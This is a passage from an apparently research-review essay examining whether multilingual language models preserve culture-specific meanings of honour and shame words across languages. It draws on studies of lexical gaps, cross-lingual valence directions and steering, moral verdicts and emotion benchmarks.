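These experiments mostly used words with undisputed translations. Wendler and colleagues chose words, mostly nouns, that are a single token in both Chinese and English. Dumas and colleagues used definitions of things that can be drawn. The 398 nouns in *When Meanings Meet* are more varied and include "culture" and "poverty". "Sinner" appears only as an example of a mistake, in which the model translated French *pécheur* ("sinner") as "fisherman" (*pêcheur*).

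Adding honour and shame words to the list would not be enough to fix this, because the scoring treats dictionary equivalents as synonyms. One of the sample prompts in *Do Llamas Work in English?* pairs French *vertu* ("virtue") with Chinese 德 (*de*). In classical Chinese texts, *de* can also mean the moral power by which a good ruler wins people over. A model that produces *de* for *vertu* gets full marks whether or not it represents this difference.

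We know from how speakers use "book" and *libro* that the words refer to the same things, so a shared representation is accurate. But Kollareth and colleagues found that English speakers apply "shame" to secret wrongs much more readily than Spanish speakers apply *vergüenza*. A model with exactly the same representation for both would be wrong about at least one of them. For thick words, strong evidence of sharing could therefore mean that the model has lost a distinction that speakers make.

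The definition experiment looks more promising. One could copy the hidden state for *hasham* from an Arabic sentence into an English prompt that asks for a definition, and see whether the answer mentions people of higher rank, which a one-word translation can't show. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study language-specific concepts, and give the example of German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods and close to nature.

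### Whether the shared space is neutral or English

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) applied the logit lens to whole sentences as well as single words. *LinguaMap* (2026) cites it as one of several studies in which models processed other languages through English-like representations, and says the Anthropic research also found English to be the default.

Other findings suggest that English is not essential to shared representations. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025) describes a series of models trained on different mixtures of languages. The models used nearly identical representations across languages, and differences between languages emerged only in the later layers. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) cites evidence that such representations depend little on the mixture. If so, the dominance of English in most training text can't fully explain them.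 Early results from EuroLLM are also consistent with this.

The two sets of findings are compatible, since models may form a shared space whatever they are trained on, and that space may lie nearer to the words of the language they have seen most. How much this matters depends on the word. It does no harm if the concept of a flower lies close to English "flower", because *fleur* covers the same plants. But if the concept behind *vergüenza* lies close to English "shame", it may also pick up the English word's strong link with guilt, which Spanish speakers reported much less. Dumas and colleagues suggest that Western cultural biases may spread through the shared space, and Wendler and colleagues propose testing concepts that carry different emotional values in different languages, but neither group tested this in these experiments.

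Many models also write out their reasoning in English before answering. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports that Qwen-3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B reason almost entirely in English even when the question is in another language. One larger Qwen model was an exception, reasoning entirely in the language of the question on a test of general knowledge. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) found that models that carry out tasks with software tools followed instructions to reason in the language of the task less than 1% of the time.

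A model could have language-neutral internal concepts and still write its reasoning in English, which creates a separate problem for thick words. If it reasons in English about whether a daughter-in-law showed *hasham*, it has to keep the Arabic word, explain it or replace it with something like "modesty". If it replaces the word, the rest of its reasoning may be about modesty rather than *hasham*.

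### Kinds of untranslatable words

Bremerman, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Translating the Untranslatable*, distinguish 13 reasons why a translation may fall short, from puns to religious references. Two of them concern single words:

- Novel words name something that other cultures lack or have no use for. Spanish *sobremesa*, the time people spend talking at the table after a meal, is their example.
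- Specificity covers words that seem to have a translation, but one that is too broad or too narrow. English "uncle" is too broad for the Chinese word for a father's younger brother.

Most honour and shame words seem to be cases of specificity. "Honour" is too broad for *'ird*, and "modesty" is both too broad and too narrow for *hasham*.

The classification has no category for words that differ mainly in evaluation. Italian *impressionato* is more negative than English "impressed", but it would have to go under specificity, which concerns how much a word describes.

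To see how people would like translators to handle such cases, Bremerman and colleagues asked bilingual speakers to rank English translations of Spanish and Japanese sentences. On average, the speakers preferred translations that added an explanation, such as keeping *sobremesa* and giving its meaning in brackets. They were apparently willing to accept a longer sentence to keep the descriptive content.

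### Korean and English words without an equivalent

*Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (Jung, Cohen and Bergen, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about what models do with gap words, which have no single-word equivalent in the other language. Its words come from an earlier list of emotion terms, described in *EVOKE* (Jung, Shin and Bergen, 2026). For that list, two bilingual speakers used dictionaries to decide which of 1,427 Korean and 1,399 English words had a single-word equivalent in the other language. Only about 4% of the words in each language did not. Korean *taptaphada*, for example, means feeling dissatisfied and uncomfortable because someone's behaviour or a situation makes it hard to meet one's expectations. English "moody" is also a gap word, although Korean has a phrase for it.

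The embedding study used only adjectives that sound natural after "I am" and "I feel". This left 19 Korean and 27 English words without a translation, and 209 Korean and 235 English words with one. The researchers put each adjective into the sentence "I am X", or its Korean counterpart, and recorded how models trained on only these two languages represented the adjective. When a model split a word into pieces, the researchers averaged their vectors.

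They then looked for each word's nearest neighbour, the word in the other language with the most similar vector. If "sad" has a Korean equivalent, some Korean word should lie close to it. A gap word should have no such close neighbour. Some words are close to almost everything, so the researchers used a corrected similarity:

score(x, y) = 2 cosine(x, y) − r(x) − r(y)

Here r(x) is the average cosine similarity between x and its ten nearest words in the other language, and r(y) is the same for y. A pair scores well only if the two words are closer to each other than they are, on average, to these neighbours.

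The result could depend on the model, the layer and how the researchers processed the vectors. They therefore used the ten combinations of model and layer that best distinguished real translations from mismatched pairs. They processed the vectors in four ways, with or without a rotation to align the languages and with or without reducing the number of dimensions. They repeated everything with 100 random splits of the translatable words into training and test sets, which gave 4,000 embedding spaces for each source language.

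In each space they calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen gap word has a lower score than a randomly chosen ordinary word. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Finally, they trained classifiers that combined scores from several kinds of space to estimate how likely each word was to be a gap word.

| | Korean words | English words |
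|---|---|---|
| Spaces with an AUC above 0.5 | 94% | 97% |
| AUC of the classifier | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Gap words the classifier found | 18 of 19 | 26 of 27 |

The percentages in the first row show how consistently gap words scored lower, not by how much. They are also weaker evidence than they seem, because every space uses the same few gap words and the vectors come from only five models. The classifiers' AUCs are more informative. An AUC of 0.81 for Korean means the classifier would rank a Korean gap word above an ordinary one about four times out of five.

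The last row depends partly on a setting that controls how many scores the classifier uses. With the loosest setting tested, the classifier found only 11 of the Korean gap words and 19 of the English ones, although the AUCs barely changed. The better setting also flags a fair number of ordinary words by mistake, so Jung and colleagues recommend the method for listing candidates for bilingual experts to check.

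The classifiers missed two words, "lovesick" and a Korean adjective that can mean either "enraged" or "in one's glory". Only one of the Korean word's meanings lacks an English equivalent, and a short sentence like "I am X" does not show which meaning is intended.

### What weak alignment can mean

A low score doesn't show that a model keeps a separate Korean concept. *Taptaphada* could have a position in a fully shared space with no English word near it, because English speakers never coined one. The finding is therefore compatible with the experiments on "book" and "lemon".

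A low similarity score also does not show how the two words differ, because either of two differences would lower it. The gap word may describe something that no word in the other language describes, as the hypothesis predicts for honour and shame. Or the other language may have a word for the same state that is more or less favourable.

The score may also reflect factors unrelated to meaning. A rare word appears in few contexts, so a model represents it less precisely, and *When Meanings Meet* found that rare words also do badly in patching. Words without an equivalent may well be rarer than words like "sad". Also, if a model breaks an unusual adjective into several pieces, the average of their vectors may represent the whole word poorly. Jung and colleagues suspect this happened with "lovesick". They do not report controlling for frequency, valence or the number of pieces.

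The choice of layers adds to this concern. The evidence for shared concepts comes largely from the middle of a model, but Jung and colleagues used only the first layer, the last few layers and one model's overall representation of the sentence. Four of their ten combinations, including the best single space for English words, use the first layer, where a model has done little to combine a word's pieces or take account of the sentence. In the spaces without rotation, even an ordinary word's nearest neighbour was its listed translation only about 40% of the time. Gap words might line up better in the middle layers, or they might stand out more clearly once ordinary words line up with their translations.

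*I don't just 'love you', I 'saranghae'* (2026), a thesis on subtitles, found that several Korean emotion words have no one-to-one English translation, but that translators used English words of similar valence for them. Translators may thus be able to preserve how positive or negative such a word is even when they can't preserve what it describes. Subtitles are weak evidence for this, because they have to be short and translators may settle for any word with roughly the right tone.

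A better test would compare the middle-layer vectors of gap words with those of ordinary words that have the same frequency and number of tokens. It would then separate each word's valence from the rest of its vector. If gap words matched their nearest neighbours in valence but not in the rest of the vector, that would support the hypothesis, at least for emotion words.

Such a test would still need a different set of words to cover shame. Korean *pukkŭrŏpta* covers both "shy" and "shameful", a range much like that of *lajja*. Because each sense has an English translation, *EVOKE* does not count the Korean word as a gap word. *Hasham* might be counted as translatable for the same reason.

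## Whether models place words on the same good-to-bad scale in every language

To separate a word's valence from the rest of its hidden state, researchers first need a valence direction inside the model. To compare *hasham* with "modesty", they also need that direction to be much the same in Arabic and English, or the two words would be on different scales. Several teams have looked for a common direction since 2025. Most found one, but their estimates of how well languages agree range from almost perfectly to hardly at all.

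### Directions built from lists of good and bad words

The highest estimates come from Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026), in *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*. They used the NRC-VAD lexicon, which scores the valence of words from 0 to 1, and kept only words that scored above 0.8 or below 0.2. They fed each word to a model on its own and averaged the hidden states of its tokens. At each layer, they then subtracted the negative words' average from the positive words' average.

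They did this in small versions of three model families, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, each with 3 or 4 billion parameters. They built one direction from English words alone and another from a pooled list of words in 11 languages: English, German, Chinese, Japanese, Indonesian, Icelandic, Estonian, Basque, Hausa, Javanese and Sundanese. For comparison, they also built separate directions for German, Chinese, Indonesian and Javanese.

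The pooled direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.94 or more with each of the five single-language directions. In Llama, the figure was above 0.99 for every language except Javanese. Javanese is a good test case, because it is unrelated to English and models see little of it in training:

| Model | Javanese and the pooled direction | Javanese and English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 0.970 | 0.968 |
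| Gemma 3 | 0.987 | 0.983 |
| Qwen3 | 0.937 | 0.912 |

Comparing a language with a pool that includes it inflates the similarity. Suppose there are n directions of length 1, and every pair has similarity s. The similarity between any one of them and their average is

√((1 + (n − 1)s) / n)

With 11 languages, unrelated directions would each have a similarity of 0.30 to the average, and directions with a pairwise similarity of 0.47 would reach 0.72. But a similarity of 0.97 to the average would require pairwise similarities of about 0.93. The direct comparisons between Javanese and English confirm that pooling explains little of the result.

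A more serious worry is that a few very large numbers can dominate a cosine similarity. For example, the vectors (100, 3) and (100, −3) have a similarity of 0.998 although their second numbers are opposite. Something similar may have happened here. Before using their directions to change a model's output, Laurent and colleagues kept only the neurons (single numbers in the hidden state) that best separated positive words from negative ones. Dropping the rest shortened the vectors by at least 90%, so nearly all of their length came from neurons the researchers did not need. Adding the full vectors to a model turned its output into gibberish.

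Word length could be one source of such large numbers. Language models often give the first token of a text a few enormous values, and averaging over a word's tokens dilutes these values more in longer words. If negative words have more tokens than positive ones in most languages, the directions would share a large component that has nothing to do with valence. This is only a guess, but it would fit the finding that in Llama the direction's length stays the same from layer 1 until the last few layers, which Laurent and colleagues interpret as a stable representation of sentiment. They do not report how similar the languages are on the selected neurons alone, which would be more informative.

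### Steering one language with a direction from another

Steering can test for a shared scale without relying on cosine similarity. If adding an English valence direction to a model's hidden states makes its Chinese output more positive, the model must be using something like that direction in Chinese too.

Laurent and colleagues had Gemini, a model from Google, write 1,000 neutral sentences, such as one about a man turning on his computer, and translate them into the other ten languages. Each model continued every sentence twice, once with a push towards positive text and once with a push towards negative text. GPT-4.1, a model from OpenAI, then judged the sentiment of the continuation, and a separate program identified its language. A continuation counted as a success only if it had the intended sentiment and was still in the language of the prompt. With the direction from English words,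 the success rates included these:

| Language of the text | Gemma 3 | Llama 3.2 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95% | 66% | 45% |
| German | 91% | 54% | 45% |
| Chinese | 87% | 34% | 53% |
| Indonesian | 82% | 39% | 43% |
| Hausa | 55% | 9% | 2% |
| Javanese | 38% | 5% | 10% |

The results for Gemma are good evidence of a shared scale. Its success rate in Javanese is low partly because only 66% of the continuations were in Javanese, while 62.5% had the intended sentiment. In a smaller check with Hausa, pushing on the selected neurons succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 16% for random neurons in the same layers.

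The lowest rates for Llama and Qwen are hard to interpret because some continuations would have the intended sentiment even without steering. If a model's unsteered output were 20% positive and 20% negative, it would "succeed" 20% of the time. A rate of 5% or 10% is therefore no evidence that the English direction works in that language. It also does not show that the model lacks a valence direction in that language, since these small models may just write the language badly.

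The pooled direction did slightly better than the English one in Indonesian, Icelandic, Estonian and Basque, by an average of 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points in each model. For Hausa, Javanese and Sundanese, only Gemma showed a clear gain, of 2 points. The pooled direction is very similar to the English one but shorter, so it may help partly by disturbing the model less. When the researchers gave the English vector the same length and applied it to the same neurons, the pooled direction still produced the intended sentiment in Hausa more often, 64.4% of the time against 61.4%, so the small difference in direction also matters.

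The instructions for GPT-4.1 defined positive text as text that presents something as good, helpful, safe, comfortable or satisfying, among other things. The experiment therefore mixed pleasantness with approval and could not show whether the models have a shared scale for judging conduct.

### A study that found much weaker agreement

Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, got very different numbers. To compare language models with recordings of brain activity, they built their valence direction from only nine short stories, one for each of eight emotions and one neutral. In the story for joy, someone receives an acceptance letter from a programme they had forgotten applying to.

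A language model wrote 50 paraphrases of each story. The researchers took the hidden state at the end of each paraphrase and averaged these states for each story, which gave nine points, one per story. They found the line along which the points vary most, the first principal component, and pointed it towards joy. In English, the direction from one version of Qwen3 separated positive from negative film reviews well without any further training, with an AUC of 0.83.

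Directions from translated stories agreed only moderately:

| Languages | Cosine similarity | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| English and Spanish | 0.47 | 62° |
| Spanish and French | 0.46 | 63° |
| English and French | 0.16 | 81° |

Even a similarity of 0.16 is higher than expected by chance, since two random directions in a 2,560-dimensional space, the size of Qwen3's hidden states, almost always have a similarity between −0.04 and 0.04. But it is far below 0.97, and French is much closer to English than Javanese is.

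The choice of model explains some of this. Radwan and colleagues do not name the model behind these three figures, but they also tested several models on the stories translated into Japanese, Arabic and Russian. With Qwen3, the directions from the translated stories classified English film reviews no better than chance. With mT0-base, a much smaller multilingual model, they did even better than the direction from the English stories. So a direction taken entirely from Arabic text can sort English text into positive and negative, at least in some models.

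However, Laurent and colleagues found a similarity of 0.91 between English and Javanese in a Qwen3 model of the same size, so differences in method must explain much of the gap.

| | Word lists | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Many single words with extreme valence scores | Nine stories in 50 paraphrases each |
| Calculation | Positive average minus negative average | Line along which the nine story averages vary most |
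| Layers | Average similarity over all layers | Second-to-last layer |
| Comparison | Single languages with a pool, and with each other | Pairs of languages |

How researchers calculate the direction probably matters most. Subtracting the average for negative words from the average for positive words gives a direction that reflects the difference between them by design. A principal component instead captures whatever varies most, which might be partly valence and partly how intense or how social the stories are. In the 14 models that Radwan and colleagues tested in English, the component accounted for only 41% to 58% of the variation between the nine points. If the mixture differs between English and French, the two components will point in different directions even if the model has the same valence direction in both languages.

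The choice of layer also matters. In the last layers, models' representations become more specific to the words of a particular language, so the second-to-last layer is poorly suited to finding what languages share. Even within English, Radwan and colleagues found a similarity of only 0.29 between the directions at the first and last layers.

Finally, averaging over a long list of words removes most of the peculiarities of individual words, but averaging over only nine stories leaves many of the peculiarities of individual stories. Fifty paraphrases of each story do not help, because all 50 versions of the disgust story are about mouldy leftovers in a fridge. The word lists probably exaggerate the similarity between languages, and the stories probably understate it.

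### What a translated word list assumes

The NRC-VAD lexicon contains valence ratings that people gave to English words. Laurent and colleagues explain in their ethics statement that the entries for other languages are automatic translations that keep the English scores. The "positive" words in the Javanese list are therefore translations of words that English speakers rated as positive, and no Javanese speaker rated them. The researchers acknowledge that this imposes an English standard, which could misrepresent politeness in Javanese, for example.

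In *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural* (2023), Havaldar, Rai and colleagues had already criticised an earlier set of emotion lexicons for 91 languages because its makers assumed that a word and its translation carry the same feeling.

Agreement between Javanese and English is thus partly built in, because the translated list determines which words count as good and which as bad. But a model need not represent the difference between good and bad words in the same way in both languages, so the similarity is still a finding about the model. The similarity cannot show that speakers of the two languages evaluate things alike.

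It also can't show whether the model rates any particular word the same way in both languages. Suppose Javanese speakers admired obedience much more than English speakers do, and a model had learned this. The Javanese word for "obedient" might then be on the wrong list, but it would be one word among hundreds. Even if 2% of the words on each list belonged on the other, the difference between the averages would shrink by only about 4%, and its direction would hardly change. The similarity could therefore be 0.97 even if the model rated every honour and shame word in the lexicon differently in the two languages.

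A word list translated from English can include a word like *hasham* only as the translation of an English word, such as "modesty", and would then give it the score for "modesty". If no English word on the list is translated as *hasham*, the list omits it.

The English scores are probably about right for most words in other languages. Most people everywhere think murder is bad, and the ratings that Osgood's team collected from teenage boys around the world were similar for most concepts. The assumption that English scores carry over is weakest for culture-specific words such as "honour" and "shame".

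This problem affects the steering results less, because whether a Chinese continuation is positive does not depend on the lexicon. The results do depend on GPT-4.1's judgements, which may reflect English standards. A native speaker of Javanese checked 150 of these judgements and agreed with 78% of them, compared with 97% agreement for English. Most of the disagreements were about whether a text was neutral.

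### Ratings and texts from speakers of each language

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, used separate valence ratings for each language rather than translated scores. English speakers had rated 13,915 English words, and Chinese speakers had rated 11,310 Chinese words.

The researchers studied versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 with a sparse autoencoder, a program that rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. These features are usually easier to interpret than single neurons. For each of 26 emotions, they found up to ten closely associated words in each language and recorded which features these words activated. In one analysis of Gemma, the English emotion words activated 8,249 of 16,384 features and the Chinese ones 7,947.

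The researchers then trained a statistical model to predict people's valence ratings from the features. The features that emotion words in both languages activated predicted the ratings about as well as all the features together, while those that emotion words in neither language activated did much worse. This contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because a feature that none of several hundred emotion words activates may seldom respond to single words at all.

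The predictions across languages are more informative. A statistical model trained only on English ratings could also predict Chinese ratings, though less accurately than one trained on Chinese ratings. So the language models' features must relate to valence similarly in both languages. The loss of accuracy might reflect real differences in how English and Chinese speakers evaluate things, but weaker representations of Chinese words would have the same effect.

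Wu and colleagues also steered the models' output towards particular emotions. They built separate vectors for English and Chinese, so this does not test whether a vector from one language works in the other.

*Emotions Where Art Thou* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025) avoids translation in another way, by using texts that people wrote in English, Spanish, German, French, Italian and Hindi. The texts ranged from social media comments to German plays of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The models were Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Ministral.

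The researchers first took artificial examples, in which the same neutral sentences had versions expressing different emotions, and found the main directions along which the hidden states varied. The strongest direction ran from anger and fear to happiness, surprise and excitement, much like valence. They then compared the average hidden state for each emotion in the human texts with the average for the same emotion in the artificial examples. The mean similarity ranged across models from 0.84 to 0.94 for English texts and from 0.83 to 0.94 for texts in other languages.

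Reichman and colleagues warn that good average agreement can coexist with local distortions. In the version of OLMo 2 trained to follow instructions, about half of the layers badly distorted the distances between texts, in English as well as in other languages. A model could have the right general layout of emotions in Hindi and still put one emotion too close to another, an error that would matter for *lajja*.

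They also trained a small network for each emotion that shifts a model's hidden states until the model names that emotion when asked what a text expresses. Before the shift, the models named the chosen emotion about 10% of the time:

| Model | English texts, after the shift | Other languages, after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 83% | 84% |
| OLMo 2 | 91% | 86% |
| Ministral | 91% | 79% |

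Ministral's average obscures some large gaps between English and the other languages. The model named happiness in 90% of the English texts but 60% of the others, while for anger it scored 100% and 97%. The networks learned to produce the right answer, so their success is weaker evidence of a common scale than the success of a fixed English direction would be.

In *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models*, Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) transferred a whole task between languages. They showed Qwen3-8B a few worked examples of labelling the emotions in English sentences, then extracted a vector that represents this task from the model's internal activity. Adding the vector while the model read Chinese sentences without any examples raised its score from 18.4 to 44.2 out of 100, slightly above the 43.5 it reached with a vector from Chinese examples.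 The model evidently represents the task of labelling emotions in much the same way in both languages, but it could still judge a particular emotion more favourably in one of them.

### Directions for right and wrong

Sentiment and emotion are closer to pleasantness than to approval. For thick concepts, a direction from morally wrong to morally right would be more useful. A model might place a word for the capacity to feel shame low on a scale of pleasantness and high on a moral one, which would be correct for *hasham* and *vergüenza*.

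Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, built directions for seven value-related concepts: commonsense morality, deontology (an ethics of duties), utilitarianism, fairness, truthfulness, toxicity and harmfulness. They worked with 16 languages and the Llama 2, Qwen and BLOOMZ model families, all now old.

For each concept, the researchers collected pairs of texts that differ in the relevant respect. One pair for harmfulness consists of a request for a tutorial on making breakfast and a request for a tutorial on making a bomb. They subtracted the model's hidden state for one text from its hidden state for the other and averaged the differences over many pairs. To test the resulting direction, they checked how often it ranked the two texts of a new pair correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The smallest model reached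 65% in its worst language, Chichewa, which made up only 0.00007% of its training text. A larger BLOOMZ model exceeded 81% in 10 of the 12 languages it had seen in training. These figures are averages over all seven concepts, from whichever layer did best.

The directions were less consistent across languages than in the later work on sentiment. In a Llama 2 model, whose training text was mostly English, the English directions were rather different from those for other languages. Directions also transferred mainly one way, from languages with a lot of training text to those with little. Xu and colleagues could still use the dominant language to control how a model behaved in other languages.

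Xu and colleagues translated all their material from English with Google Translate, so the problem of the translated word list arises here too. If an English dataset classifies an act as wrong, so does its Tamil translation, whatever Tamil speakers think of the act. They acknowledge that cultures may interpret the same value differently, for instance by putting individual responsibility or social obligations first, and leave this to future research.

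The later studies improve on theirs by using newer models, and Wu and colleagues and Reichman and colleagues also replace translations with ratings and texts from speakers of each language. But those two studies concern emotion. A moral direction derived from judgements people made in their own languages would combine the strengths of both approaches.

### Pride and shame in English and Japanese

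Havaldar and colleagues came closest to testing the hypothesis on a shame word. They asked whether multilingual models preserve differences in what emotion words mean across languages, or whether training in many languages shifts their meanings towards the English ones.

The study covered 271 emotions in English, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. It represented each emotion by averaging the vectors of two short sentences, such as "I feel joy" and "I am joyful". Machine translation produced the sentences in the other three languages, and native speakers checked some of the translations. The vectors came from XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model widely used at the time, and from four similar models, each trained on a single language.

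Because separate models have unrelated coordinates, the researchers compared distances. They measured how far joy is from every other emotion in one model, did the same in another, and correlated the two lists. They repeated this for all 271 emotions and averaged the correlations. Thompson and colleagues compared the neighbourhoods of words in a similar way.

| Language | Similarity to English, separate models | Similarity to English, multilingual model | Similarity between the language's own model and the multilingual one |
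|---|---|---|---|
| English | | | 0.758 |
| Spanish | 0.222 | 0.628 | 0.318 |
| Chinese | 0.213 | 0.437 | 0.378 |
| Japanese | 0.055 | 0.485 | 0.332 |

Separate English and Japanese models arranged emotion words in almost entirely different ways, but the two languages' arrangements were moderately similar in the multilingual model. The last column suggests that this is because Japanese changed more than English. The English arrangement stayed mostly the same in the multilingual model, whereas those of the other languages changed a great deal. Havaldar and colleagues conclude that the multilingual model anchors other languages to English.

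Some of the movement towards English could be an improvement. The single-language models had different training texts, as the researchers point out, and this alone would make their vectors less alike. People's judgements also suggest that 0.055 is far too low. Kwon and colleagues and De Deyne and colleagues found correlations of 0.72 to 0.80 between languages in such judgements. The measures differ, but a model in which English and Japanese emotions are moderately similar may well be closer to the truth than two models in which they are unrelated.

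The English model may also have been the most similar to XLM-RoBERTa in its design and training text, which would explain its high score in the last column. A large amount of English training text does not always bring other languages closer to English, since Xu and colleagues found that it set English apart in Llama 2. The evidence suggests a drift towards English, but it does not distinguish the loss of real cultural differences from the removal of noise.

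Psychologists have reported that Americans accept pride more readily than Japanese people do, and shame less readily. Havaldar and colleagues therefore expected pride to have a more positive valence in English than in Japanese, and shame a more negative one. They also expected pride to have higher arousal in English.

To check this, they built a valence direction and an arousal direction from words for other emotions, averaging the English and Japanese versions. They measured where "I am proud" and "I am ashamed" fell along these directions in both languages, using ordinary XLM-RoBERTa and a version trained to give translations the same vector. As they had predicted, pride was slightly more positive and shame slightly more negative in English than in Japanese, but English pride did not have higher arousal. They call the result inconclusive.

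The difference for shame agrees with what Romney's team found among people, who placed "shame" further towards the unpleasant end than *hazukashii*. But the model might place all Japanese emotions slightly nearer the middle of the scale than English ones, which would make pride look less positive and shame less negative in Japanese. Comparing the positions of joy and sadness in the two languages would help to rule this out. The sentences also describe a momentary feeling, so even a clear difference would not have shown whether the model treats the capacity for shame as a good quality in either language.

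None of the later studies compares a shame or honour term across languages. Wu and colleagues' 26 emotions include awkwardness but neither shame nor pride, and the emotion categories used by Reichman and colleagues and Xue and colleagues also leave out both. Radwan and colleagues built a direction for shame, as one of 20 further concepts, but they report no comparison of it between languages. The shame direction also separated the opposite ends of the other concepts fairly well, with an average AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.83 for a typical direction. This suggests that it captured much general negativity as well as whatever is specific to shame.

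## How models use moral and emotional words when the language changes

A word's position in a model's hidden states does not show whether the model would apply the word to the same cases as native speakers. To find out, researchers could describe a young woman who falls silent when her father-in-law comes in, ask a model in Arabic whether she showed *hasham*, and compare its answers with those of Awlad 'Ali women. Most published tests of model output are more general. Researchers ask models for moral verdicts, likely emotions or the moral of a story.

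### Moral verdicts in six languages

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave models moral dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The current version, revised in 2026, covers 13 models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. Each model had to reason step by step in the language of the dilemma and then judge whether an action was permissible.

Some of the dilemmas were translations from English or Chinese. For others, speakers of each language had supplied the judgements. The researchers used a weighted F1 score to measure how well the models agreed with these speakers. For each possible answer, F1 combines how often a model is right when it gives that answer with how often it gives that answer when it should. A perfect score is 1.

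| Language | Agreement with its own speakers (F1) |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

Mistranslated labels cannot explain this gap, because each language had its own labels. Models also did slightly better in English than in Chinese on dilemmas that Chinese annotators had judged. However, all the scores on these dilemmas were low, and the highest, 0.51, was in Russian.

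The explanations differed less than the verdicts. Farid and colleagues had a second model score how much each explanation drew on each of ten ethical theories. Utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences, had the largest share in five languages, and deontology had the largest share in Hindi.

Two problems weaken the conclusion that the models reason alike across languages and only judge differently. The verdicts come from all 13 models, but the explanations come from just one, Qwen-3.5-27B, which had the best average score and may be more consistent across languages than the others. The ten theories are also broad. An argument that a woman should lower her eyes before her father-in-law might count as deontology whether it appealed to *hasham*, religious duty or good manners. Because "permissible" is a thin concept, the verdicts show how models evaluate whole cases but not which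 thick concepts, if any, they used.

### Cultural difference or weak competence

A model could give different verdicts in Hindi than in English because it has learned to judge as Hindi speakers do, or because it handles Hindi badly. If it had learned their standards, its Hindi answers should match Hindi speakers' judgments about as well as its English answers match English speakers' judgments, but the scores suggest that they match less well.

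The Hindi score is so low that unfamiliarity with Indian values can hardly explain it either. If there are two possible answers and each is right half the time, tossing a coin scores about 0.5 and always giving the same answer scores about 0.33. A model that applied American standards to Hindi dilemmas would presumably still get the clear cases right and do better than a coin. A score of 0.32 suggests that many of the models gave nearly the same answer every time or failed to give a usable one. (Disagreement among the Hindi speakers could also lower the score, since even a perfect model can match only the majority.)

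Farid and colleagues also checked whether the models' choices followed the moral values of the people who had judged the dilemmas, as measured by a questionnaire. In Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, none of these values predicted the models' choices. This is further evidence, though not strong evidence, against the idea that a model takes on a community's values when it switches to that community's language. Models that are close to guessing in Arabic and Hindi would show no such link whatever values they had learned.

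When the language changes, the culture reflected in a model's answers and the quality of those answers can also change together. Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, asked five models for advice on 20 everyday matters in six languages, and another model rated the answers. Answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew scored lower than those in English, Chinese and Portuguese. To rule out bias against Hindi in the ratings, the researchers translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers originally written in English still scored higher.

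They then translated all the answers into English and used a model to classify each by the culture it reflected. The result usually matched the culture associated with the original language, although the questions contained nothing cultural. Switching to Hindi therefore made the advice worse and more recognisably Indian. But a few place names or currencies could be enough to identify the culture, so the models giving the advice may not have evaluated anything differently.

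### Emotions that people expect to feel

One way to separate culture from competence is to keep the people the same and change the language of the question. *CULEMO* (Belay, Haj Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) provides data for this. The team wrote 400 questions about how one would feel in a certain situation and put them to people in the United States, the United Arab Emirates, Germany, Ethiopia, India and Mexico. At least five people per country chose from joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt and no particular emotion. The majority answers in Germany and India matched on 29% of the questions, and no two countries matched on more than 55%.

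Models then had to predict each country's answers. GPT-4 was right 54% of the time when the question was in English and mentioned that the person lived in Ethiopia, but 29% of the time when it was in Amharic. Since the correct answers were the same, GPT-4 evidently knew more about Ethiopian reactions than it could use in Amharic, which is a failure of competence. For India it scored 40% in both English and Hindi, so the language was not the obstacle, and GPT-4 may have known too little about how Indians react.

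One question was about parents who arrange a marriage without asking their child. The majority answer was anger in the United States and the Emirates, and no particular emotion in the other four countries. GPT-4 predicted anger for all six.

The majority answer among German participants was "no particular emotion" for 87% of the questions, so a program that always gave this answer would have been 87% accurate. The best model was 72% accurate. A high score for Germany is therefore weak evidence that a model understands German emotions. These models date from 2024 or earlier and are well behind current ones.

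When Belay and colleagues sorted the answers into positive, negative and neutral, GPT-4's accuracy in Hindi rose from 40% to 62%. GPT-4 may have known the valence of a reaction better than the specific emotion, but choosing among three options is also easier than choosing among six. The three-option version tests only valence, while the six-option version also tests some descriptive content, because anger and sadness are both negative but respond to different things. Neither version tests whether people approve of the emotions they feel.

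The benchmark also cannot show whether a model understands shame, because its guidelines required participants to count shame as guilt. Kollareth and colleagues found that speakers of Spanish and Malayalam clearly distinguish the two. An Indian participant who would have felt *lajja* had to choose guilt or an even less suitable emotion.

### The language of the dilemma and the language of the reasoning

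When a model changes its verdict in Chinese, it may have understood the dilemma differently or reasoned about it differently. Most studies change the language of the dilemma and the language of the reasoning together. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, changed them separately, for example by having a model read a dilemma in English and reason about it in Chinese. In one dilemma, rich parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English and sided with them in Chinese.

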